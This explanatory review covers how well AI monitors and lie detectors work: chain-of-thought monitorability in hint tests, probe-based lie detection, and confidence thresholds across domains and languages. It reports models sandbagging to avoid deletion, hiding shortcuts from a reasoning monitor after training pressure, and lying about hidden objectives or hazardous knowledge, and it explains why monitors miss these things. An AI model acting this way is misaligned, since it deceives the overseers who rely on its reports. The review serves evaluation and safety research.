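Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks hint tests down by what the hint leads the model to do. The report compares Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, with another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at similar output lengths, because longer reasoning is often easier to monitor.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
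| Task gaming | Uses a planted answer, such as leaked grading information | Beam higher on one version of the test, though with wide intervals; the two about equal on a version with an encoded answer |
| Deference | Uses an answer because an authority figure supposedly endorses it | Beam about 0.90, GLM-5.3-Flash 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Conformity | Changes an ethical judgement to match the user's opinion | Both low |
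| Sandbagging | Answers wrongly after reading that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion | Monitor detects it in Beam with high accuracy; no score for GLM-5.3-Flash |

Beam's reasoning reveals deference far better than conformity, even though both involve yielding to someone else's view. A developer who tested only deference would misjudge how well a monitor can detect flattery of the user.

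GLM-5.3-Flash has no sandbagging score because the instructions rarely made it underperform, and Reflection AI omits a score when fewer than 10% of questions show a reliable effect. The model may be less willing to sandbag, but the missing score doesn't show whether a monitor would notice if it did. An average of the available scores would also cover different behaviours for the two models.

Reflection AI uses a two-stage filter, introduced by Guan and colleagues in 2025, to choose which questions to score. The model answers each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. The filter uses a random 18 responses from each set to decide whether to keep the question, and only the other 12 count towards the score. It keeps a question if, in the 18, the behaviour is more common with the intervention by more than 1.96 standard errors. It later drops the question if the effect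 is zero or negative in the 12 scoring responses from each set.

The split limits how much chance distorts the score. Suppose a hint raises the rate of the hinted answer from 40% to 60%. With 18 responses in each set, the question will usually pass only if chance exaggerates the difference, for example to 12 hinted answers against 6. The true $R$ is one third, but the estimate from the selected responses is one half. A monitor that flags a third of the hinted answers would get a sensitivity of 1 with the true $R$ and only 0.67 with the exaggerated one. Scoring on fresh responses removes most of this bias. Xiong and colleagues use the same few responses to drop questions and to score them, so their results lack this protection.

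### When a task needs no written steps

Emmons and colleagues ask a language model to rate reasoning text without using hints. It gives separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains every step a person would need). One of their examples asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. Reasoning that only takes the square root of 25 is perfectly legible but scores 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. A complete derivation in German scores 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility if the question was in English.

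The researchers tested five models from 2025 on four difficult benchmarks. As a share of the maximum, average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. These scores are very high, but averaging over all four benchmarks could hide much lower scores on some tasks. For example, a model with perfect coverage on 90% of tasks and 50% coverage on the rest would average 95%. Some of the rated reasoning had serious gaps. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes gave a solution that did not appear in its reasoning, and Qwen3 235B sometimes guessed at a crucial step without marking it as a guess.

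Emmons and colleagues rate only correct answers to hard questions. They exclude wrong answers because a confused model may write poor reasoning, which would make a lack of ability hard to distinguish from a lack of transparency. The scores therefore don't cover the reasoning behind errors, which a reviewer might most want to read.

They exclude easy tasks because a model may not need written steps to solve them. If it can work out an answer internally, the text before the answer may be a clear and complete justification that played no part in producing it. On a hard enough task, the model has to write down intermediate steps to succeed, so a reader can inspect at least part of the process.

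This argument can be reconciled with Xiong and colleagues' finding that harder questions are less monitorable if we distinguish solving a question from copying a hint. Solving a hard question may take many written steps, but copying a suggested answer takes none, however hard the question is. Xiong and colleagues suggest that when a model can't derive the answer, it may fall back on the hint without explaining that it did so. Monitorability therefore depends on whether the behaviour the monitor is looking for needs written steps.

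A model's written reasoning can leave out what a monitor needs, even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) includes a task in which a model diagnoses thyroid disease from details such as age, sex and laboratory values, and a monitor has to work out whether a particular detail was a key factor in the diagnosis. The model might need to write out its reasoning to reach the right diagnosis and still not show which details decided it.

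### A misleading improvement

A score based on what a model mentions can improve because the model mentions less. Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Fu and colleagues cite a related 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to conceal such shortcuts.

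A count of the shortcuts a model mentions in its reasoning depends on both how often it takes them and how often it discloses them. OpenAI's rate of unconfessed violations has the same problem. To separate the two frequencies, an evaluator needs evidence of shortcuts that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as a check of the code the model wrote. The confusion is particularly harmful when comparing domains, because if a model takes shortcuts equally often in all of them, the domain where it mentions them least will look the safest.

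### Lie detection by type of lie

In these studies, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. A wrong answer that the model believes is only an error. Researchers usually infer what a model believes from what it says consistently when it has no reason to lie. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) applies this definition to 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models in seven settings.

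Some lie detectors are language models that read the conversation and judge whether a response is a lie. Others are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A follow-up probe comes closer to self-monitoring. It adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the answer, and reads the activations at that point. It uses the model's internal reaction to a question about its own honesty, rather than an answer the model chose to give.

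Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B in four of the settings:

- **Convincing game:** the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender secret:** researchers have trained the model to know the user's gender and deny knowing it.
- **Harmful choice:** the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the context suggests a harmful purpose.
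- **Knowledge denial:** the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer.

The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing lies from honest responses. The "early" and "late" layers are about 20% and 66% of the way through the network, and the last column is the plain average.

| Detector | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harmful choice | Knowledge denial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
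| Standard probe, early layer | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Standard probe, late layer | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Follow-up probe, early layer | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Follow-up probe, late layer | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Probe trained on the same setting, late layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Here the averages hide successes as well as failures. At the late layer, the standard probe has a good signal in the convincing game and a strongly inverted one for denials of knowledge, but its average of 0.46 suggests almost no signal. The follow-up probe never scores far above chance and is also inverted for denials at the late layer, so it doesn't solve the problem. For the last row, the researchers trained a probe on half of each setting's examples and tested it on the other half. Its high scores mean that lies and honest responses differ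 detectably within each setting, but not in the same way across settings.

The share of lies caught can also hide an inversion. In the harmful-choice setting, the late-layer probe flagged 76% of lies at its default threshold, but its AUROC of 0.31 means it must also have flagged more than half of the honest responses.

Moustafa and colleagues also compared probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions, a mixture of all three, and standard data without these examples. No type of lie was best throughout. At the early layer, exaggerations were best in the convincing game, fabrications in the harmful-choice setting, and omissions for denials of knowledge. At the late layer, fabrications were best in the convincing game and omissions in both harm-related settings. The mixture was never the best. These results concern which lies make good training examples, not which are hardest to detect,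 and the researchers ran no significance tests.

The inversion for denials is less extreme in some other models. With Gemma-2-27B, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.35 for denials and 0.67 in the convincing game.

### Why denials of knowledge are hard to detect

A false denial of knowledge can use exactly the same words as an honest one, so a reader who sees only the reply can't tell which it is without knowing what the model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports 139 lies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, of which 125 are denials of knowledge. In 78 lies and 112 honest responses, the whole reply is "I do not know the answer."

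As a result, a judge model that reads the conversation can't detect these lies, even though it is the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall. A developer who chose the judge for its overall score would have no protection against a model that conceals dangerous knowledge.

Wording can also produce a high score without any lie detection. For Llama, a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 in this setting, because most of the lies are denials and many of the honest responses aren't. On the denials alone, the rule would score 0.5. This is like the geography and law example, where the good pooled score came only from the difference between the subjects. The 0.95 in the table above is also harder to interpret as a result, since a probe trained on this setting could have learned to recognise denials.

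To look for a signal that doesn't depend on wording, Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial into the model's reply to 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could. They used the difference in average activations between the two groups to measure whether the model could answer a question. This measure separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the benchmark's four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so differences in topic could have contributed to the separation.

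The threshold causes a separate problem. Liars' Bench sets it so that a detector flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. On Llama, a probe at the middle layer usually scores false denials of knowledge higher than honest answers, but it flags none of them at this threshold. A probe at layer 20 fails for a different reason. Its AUROC for the same lies is 0.12, which means it usually scores them lower than honest answers.

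### Prompted lies and trained lies

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies that a prompt requests with lies that training instils. For the prompted lies, they told 31 open models to answer trivia questions honestly or falsely and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the trained lies, they created 13 versions of two Qwen models with hidden behaviours, such as making deliberate mistakes in English mathematics questions or inventing citations. Each version mentions its behaviour in its reasoning but denies it in its answer when a user asks.

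The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
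| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors did well on prompted lies and poorly on trained ones. The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so a useful signal remained and much of the loss came from the threshold.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the drop by prompting an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. The first and third detectors were still near chance, so they failed on this kind of lie even when the model had no special training. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably caused its weakness on the trained model.

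A judge that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but its usefulness depends heavily on the model. On prompted lies it scored 0.98 for GLM-5.1, which writes out its reasoning, and 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't have a separate reasoning stage. For Llama, the probe trained on true and false statements scored 0.84.

Asking the model directly is the simplest honesty test, but some models confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours, with 40 questions on each. It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of them, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. A version of Llama trained to pursue a hidden objective agreed that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. Its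 answers depended so much on wording that neither an admission nor a denial was good evidence.

### Does the test model believe what it denies?

A detector can get a low score because the test mislabels some statements as lies. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. If the training changed the model's belief, or taught it to repeat the sentence without any belief, then the sentence isn't a lie. A detector that looks for a conflict between belief and statement would be right to find none, but the test would count this as a miss.

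Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the relevant belief. They tested some of the gender-secret models on tasks where the user's gender matters indirectly, such as translating into French. An earlier model meant to believe the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time, and the male version from Liars' Bench did so 49% of the time. In Cooney and colleagues' own versions, the intended belief appeared in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other.

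The harmful-choice setting has a different labelling problem because its labels depend on the benchmark's answer key. An answer counts as a lie if the model gives the correct option in harmless contexts but another option in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. It disagreed with 34% of the labels on responses marked as lies and 13% of those on responses marked as honest. The checker may also have made mistakes, and the researchers are unsure how much the disputed labels affect the results.

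If 34% of the supposed lies were honest and looked like other honest responses, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83. But random labelling errors only pull a score towards 0.5, so they can't turn a good detector into one that scores 0.12 or 0.13. The inversion for denials of knowledge needs another explanation, such as the wording of the replies.

Checking beliefs more carefully introduces its own bias, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states is a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This made the labels more reliable but removed the lies that a judge reading the reasoning would have been most likely to miss. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the judge's score of 0.82.

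## What does one confidence threshold do in a domain where confidence misleads?

A single confidence threshold can miss most of the errors in a domain where confidence misleads, even while the whole system's accuracy goes up. That domain can then account for most of the unreviewed errors, even if it is small.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent acts when its confidence is at least 80 and otherwise escalates to a reviewer, who corrects any error. It handles 900 tasks in domain A and 100 in domain B. In A it gets 10% of tasks wrong, and the threshold sends 80% of those errors to the reviewer. In B it gets 40% wrong, and the threshold sends only 10% of those errors to the reviewer.

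| Domain | Tasks | Errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Both | 1,000 | 130 | 76 | 54 |

Domain B accounts for a tenth of the work but two thirds of the missed errors, partly because its error rate is higher and partly because the threshold catches a smaller share of its errors. If the threshold caught 80% of the errors in B too, 8 would get through there, or 31% of a much smaller total of 26 missed errors.

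The number of missed errors also depends on the mix of tasks. If B grows to 300 of the 1,000 tasks, the threshold misses 14 errors in A and 108 in B. The total rises from 54 to 122, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed, and the share of errors caught falls from 58% to 36%. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found this kind of failure when they tested small open models on multiple-choice questions. They set a single threshold to keep the error rate within a budget. When the mix of question groups shifted, error rates within groups exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials.

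A threshold also escalates some right answers, and this determines whether the remaining answers in a domain become more accurate. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy in the domain, $t$ the share of its right answers that pass the threshold, and $f$ the share of its wrong answers that pass. The accuracy of the answers it acts on is

$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f},$$

which is higher than $a$ exactly when $t$ is greater than $f$. Suppose the threshold escalates 10% of right answers in A and 30% in B. In A, accuracy rises from 90% to 98%. In B, 42 right answers and 36 wrong ones pass, so accuracy falls from 60% to 54%. Over both domains it rises from 87% to 93%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the threshold works.

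The reviewer's time in B is also poorly used. The 22 tasks the agent escalates there contain four errors, while 22 tasks picked at random would contain about nine.

### Confidence that never falls below the threshold

When a model states nearly the same confidence every time, a threshold either passes almost everything or escalates almost everything. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) reports a case where almost everything would pass. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered twelve short factual questions, such as the atomic number of tungsten and the year of Gauss's birth, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. It gave eleven answers a 100 and the other a 95. The scoring program marked four answers wrong, all rated 100, so a rule that escalates answers below 80 would have caught none of them. Raising the threshold to 100 would have escalated only the answer rated 95, the date when the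 Library of Alexandria burned, which the program marked right.

The program marked four answers wrong, but two of them were correct. It compared strings of text, so it rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the answer key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". One of the other two is arguable. Flash said that the Hawaiian alphabet has 12 letters, which is the traditional count, though it has 13 counting the sign for the glottal stop.

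"Never triggers" is based on only two errors, so it is weak evidence about anything beyond these twelve questions. Both errors had a confidence above 80, but the Wilson interval for that proportion runs from 34% to 100%. Three other models in Oliveira's panel of eight, including DeepSeek-R1, each gave one confidence value for all twelve questions. Yet R1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.769 in Cacioli's Atlas, so a model that gives the same confidence on a dozen questions can still vary it on others.

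Oliveira's main result is a gap of 47 points between two of Flash's scores. Flash scored 41 on the twelve factual questions, the worst in the panel, and 88 on 24 other questions, the best. On those 24, it rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and was more confident when its answers were right. The two scores come from different formulas, so they aren't on the same scale. The lower score also includes penalties for flat confidence, and Oliveira set the cut-offs for these after seeing the data. Without the penalties, Oliveira reports 60 for Flash and 88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the published formula gives 67 for Flash's twelve answers, or 83 if the two misgraded ones count as right.

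Oliveira calls the test exploratory. None of its five tasks met the reliability standard Oliveira had set, and Oliveira writes that varied confidence on another set of factual questions would undermine the finding. Only the flat confidence remains after these corrections.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, provides much stronger evidence that such a signal exists in a product. On general-knowledge questions from two benchmarks, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 and had an AUROC of 0.471, with an interval from 0.456 to 0.485. The interval lies just below 0.5, the value expected by chance, but for practical purposes the model's confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model was wrong with a confidence of at least 80 on 67.9% of the questions, and a threshold of 80 would let all of those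 errors through without review.

A model can have a useful internal confidence signal even when the confidence it states is useless. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the open model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions about images of varying quality. Its mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even for dim images where its accuracy was 22%. An internal confidence signal for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99. Each condition had only about 100 images, and the model made few errors in the easiest ones, but the difference between the two signals is large. A threshold on the internal signal could have caught errors that a threshold on stated confidence would miss.

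### Higher confidence on wrong answers

When a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, a confidence threshold is worse than useless, because it sends right answers to the reviewer and lets wrong ones through. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found signs of this inversion in three of six models. A boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 had each answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Given all three answers, each model matched them to the writers and rated its confidence in each match. Lee varied the order of the texts and the introductions, and scored 3,225 responses.

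The boy's answer is formal and cautious, and ends by saying that he is content but unsure if he is happy. The man's answer is about season tickets for ice hockey. Most of the models did poorly:

| Model | Accuracy, no introduction | Mean confidence, no introduction | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87 | −0.14 |
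| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88 | 0.02 |

Random matching would get a third of the answers right. DeepSeek V4 assigned the boy's answer to one of the adults 90% of the time. The correlations in the last column pool four versions of the task. They are significantly negative for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, and Lee concludes that sending these models' low-confidence answers to a reviewer would misdirect the review. The effect is modest, however, since even GPT-4o's correlation of −0.27 corresponds to only 7% of the variation.

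Using one threshold for several models would cause more trouble here than the inversion does. At a threshold of 80, Claude Fable 5 would escalate most of its answers, even though nearly all of them are right, while DeepSeek V4 would act on most of its answers, even though about three quarters of them are wrong.

Lee's explanation is that the models treated formal writing as a sign of age. This fits the reasons the models gave, which included things like emotional maturity, but Lee didn't test it by varying the formality of the texts. If the explanation is right, the same cue produced both the answer and the confidence, so the more adult the boy's text seemed, the more likely a model was to choose an adult and the higher its confidence in that choice.

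Experiments on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, suggest how confidence can become attached to an answer in this way. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), researchers replaced a wrong answer the model had given with a different one and measured the change in its confidence. Confidence fell by a similar amount whether the new answer was right or just another plausible wrong one. The model's confidence therefore depended on whether the answer was its own, and hardly at all on whether it was true.

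This alone would make confidence uninformative. For confidence to be inverted, the model must also rely on a cue that is misleading in that domain, and most misleading on the tasks the model gets wrong. Where the cue is reliable, the same process produces a good signal. A model can therefore judge itself the same way in every domain and still have confidence that works on average but is inverted in one of them.

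Letting the model decide when to abstain, instead of applying an external threshold, may not avoid the problem. Gemma 3 27B abstained less often when Kumaran and colleagues altered its internal activations to raise its confidence, and more often when they lowered it. A model that relies on its confidence this way will probably answer in the domains where its confidence is too high.

### Inversions that come from the choice of items

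Lee chose texts that run against the stereotype, which makes it possible to separate a writer's age from the style of the writing but also makes an inversion more likely. Selecting tasks on which a strong cue misleads means selecting confident errors, and enough of these can make a good signal look inverted.

To see how, imagine a model that judges 1,000 texts. On 500 of them the cue is strong, so it states 90% confidence and gets 450 right. On the other 500 the cue is weak, so it states 60% and gets 300 right. It is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.70. A researcher who is interested in failures now builds a test from all 50 confident errors and one in ten of the other texts:

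| Stated confidence | Right, all texts | Wrong, all texts | Right, in the test | Wrong, in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 30 | 20 |

In the test, the model is right on 47% of the texts where its stated confidence is 90% and on 60% of those where it is 60%. Its AUROC is 0.44. The model has not changed, and this inversion exists only in the selected texts.

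Lee's study is also uncertain because it uses only three texts. Each model judged them repeatedly, so a negative correlation may mean little more than that the text with the most misleading style got the highest confidence. Lee acknowledges that the significance tests for the correlations treat repeated judgments of the same text as independent. Lee presents the study as a demonstration that the failure can occur and can be severe, not as an estimate of how often it occurs.

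A similar selection can happen without a designed study, such as when a developer uses complaints about confident mistakes as a test set. To find out whether a domain is really inverted, the developer has to define it by something known before the model answers, such as subject or language, and include the tasks that went well.

### Why a higher threshold can lower accuracy

Some groups of tasks meet that requirement and still have misleading confidence. In the founding study, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested image classifiers and an early language model, BERT, on five datasets. In each dataset, some attribute usually goes with the right answer but has no necessary connection to it. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube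 instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by right answer and attribute. They then raised the confidence threshold step by step and measured the accuracy of the predictions that remained. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy at the start did not always benefit:

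| Dataset | Question | Misleading attribute | Accuracy in the worst group as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
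| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, a confidence threshold that made the model abstain on half of all examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, widening the gap between them. On CelebA, the worst group was usually blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos, a group so small that it hardly affects the average. The model got most of this group wrong, and the more confident it was, the more likely it was to be wrong.

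Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin. The margin of a prediction equals its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here starts at 0, when the model is completely undecided. A confident right answer therefore lies far to the right of zero and a confident error far to the left. A threshold $\tau$ removes everything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(x)$ is the share of margins at or below $x$, the accuracy of the remaining predictions is

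$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

Accuracy is the right tail of the distribution divided by the sum of both tails. Raising the threshold improves accuracy as long as the left tail shrinks by a larger proportion than the right.

The main theorem gives conditions under which accuracy only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The distribution of margins must be symmetric, and the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function $F$ must be concave below the mean, as it is for bell curves and many other common shapes. Accuracy then rises steadily if the model is right at least half the time with no threshold, and falls steadily if it is right less than half the time. When most answers are right, the centre of the distribution lies to the right of zero, so confident errors are further from the centre than equally confident right answers. Tails shrink proportionally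 faster further from the centre, so raising the threshold removes a larger proportion of the errors than of the right answers. When most answers are wrong, the positions are reversed.

Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 illustrate this. Margins average 1 in a strong domain with 90% of the tasks and −0.25 in a weak domain with the other 10%:

| | No threshold | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
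|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, strong domain | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| Accuracy, weak domain | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| Accuracy, both together | 80% | 91% | 97% |
| Share of remaining errors that are in the weak domain | 30% | 53% | 77% |

An operator who responds to errors by raising the threshold would see the average improve each time, while the weak domain got worse and produced a growing share of the errors.

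A group that starts above 50% accuracy doesn't always improve as the confidence threshold rises, because real margins aren't always symmetric. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group started above 50%, but its distribution had a long tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold increased. Jones and colleagues extend the theorem only to distributions that lean in the same direction as the existing trend, such as a long tail of confident right answers where accuracy is already rising, so it doesn't cover this case.

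### Comparison with an even-handed threshold

A confidence threshold can raise accuracy in every group and still help the weak groups less than it should. Jones and colleagues measure this by comparing the threshold with a group-agnostic reference. The reference keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions as the real threshold, but gives right predictions the same chance of passing in every group, and does the same for wrong ones. No one could use it in practice, because it requires knowing which predictions are right.

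In the example, the real threshold passes 54 of 130 errors and 771 of 870 right answers across domains A and B. If it passed the same proportions in B alone, accuracy among the answers that pass there would be 76%, up from 60% for all of B's answers. It is actually 54%.

On the worst groups in the five datasets, the real thresholds did substantially worse than this reference. Jones and colleagues prove that matching the reference is hard. If accuracy is above 50% in both the worst group and the rest, the worst group can match it at every threshold only if it has a higher density of answers on which the model is almost undecided. That density must be higher than in the rest by at least the ratio of the error rates. With error rates of 10% in A and 40% in B, B would need at least four times A's density of such answers. If two groups have margin distributions of the same log-concave shape, such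 as a bell curve, and one is shifted to the left, the worse group does no better than the reference at any threshold. CheXpert-device came close to this case.

These results suggest reducing the differences in accuracy before applying a threshold. Jones and colleagues did so with group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. The trained models had similar accuracy and more similar margin distributions across groups. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in the worst groups about as fast as the reference did, with small gaps on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels during training, which developers don't always have.

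There were a few exceptions at high thresholds. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell in two groups when the model answered only about a fifth of the examples. The researchers checked the 20 most confident predictions in those groups and found that the dataset had the wrong label for 17. Few predictions remain at high thresholds, so a handful of labelling mistakes can look like confident errors by the model.

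Changing the confidence score instead of the training has given mixed results. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares two scores in models that match images with text. One is the gap between a model's two highest-rated options, and the other is the highest rating. When the models answered 80% of the Waterbirds images, differences between groups in the share answered were 2.5 to 5.5 times as large with the gap score as with the highest rating. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed the gap score, which is direct evidence that a misleading cue can change confidence. But using the highest rating led to more errors overall, and on a second dataset it raised the error rate in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

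### One threshold for many languages

Studies of newer language models have found that a threshold can fail in two ways when users change language. The system may accept more wrong answers, or it may escalate many more right ones. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) found both failures in models that, like Laya, give a probability for each option in a list. For each model, they set a threshold on English examples so that about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, then applied it to eleven other languages.

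On XNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, the main effect of using one threshold was more errors. In the six models that could be assessed, 7.8% to 12.4% of accepted answers were wrong in German and French. Every model had a higher error rate in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, four languages with little text on the web, and one model's rate averaged 22.4% across them. On MASSIVE, which tests whether models can identify what a user's request is for, error rates mostly stayed near the target, but the models accepted fewer answers. One model, Jev, accepted 46.8% of requests in English and 10.8% in Swahili.

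The second kind of failure is easy to miss because the accepted answers are still mostly accurate. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 MASSIVE requests in 51 languages to three commercial models and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 72% of correctly classified requests passed in English and 51% in Swahili. No more than 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong in any language, so the harm was mainly extra work for reviewers and delays for the users waiting on them.

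Calibration error didn't reveal this. For GPT-6 Luna, expected calibration error in every other language was within 1.8 percentage points of the English figure, but the share of accepted requests was up to 32 points lower. A well-calibrated model can show such a gap, since it should be less confident in a language where it is less accurate. But accuracy explains only part of the gap, because English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points after Yao and colleagues adjusted every language to the same accuracy.

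In other tests, the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones too poorly for any threshold to work well. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on 500 multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, using token probabilities to measure confidence. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Starting with the questions where it was most confident, a model could answer an average of 7.6% of the questions in an African language before its error rate exceeded its error rate on all the English questions. If confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the average would have been 50.8%. Low accuracy and poor discrimination therefore each account for about half of the lost coverage.

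This doesn't prove that the models are worse at judging themselves in African languages. Their confidence also ranked answers poorly on the hardest English questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly selected hard English questions to bring English accuracy down to the African-language level, the AUROC gap nearly disappeared. Matching questions by their difficulty in English left 54% to 91% of the gap, depending on the method, but the models still got fewer of those questions right in the African languages. The explanation makes little difference to someone setting a threshold, because the system would have to escalate more than nine in ten African-language questions to match the English error rate.

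## How should results be broken down and reported?

A breakdown by domain reveals a failure only if the domains match the areas where the model's confidence is unreliable. A developer who reports results only for law, medicine and science will miss a gap like the one Grimbly found between English and African languages, which separate results for each language would show. The choice of domains therefore matters at least as much as the choice of summary score. Some of the clearest evidence on how to choose domains comes from medical imaging.

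### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance and patients' outcomes. It arises because labels are coarser than the conditions they describe. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, both near the centre of the lung and at its edge. A model can miss many tumours of a rare kind and still score well on lung cancer overall.

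The researchers found such subsets in three collections of X-rays. AUROC here measures how well a model ranks X-rays that show a condition above those that don't:

| Task | Measure | All cases | A strong subset | A weak subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Share detected | 98.1% | 100% (moderately displaced) | 90.0% (subtle) |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal hardware) | 0.76 (degenerative disease) |
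| Collapsed lung | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 (chest drain) | 0.77 (no chest drain) |

The result for collapsed lungs is the most worrying. As in Jones and colleagues' X-ray test, the model does worse on patients without a chest drain, who are untreated and still in danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

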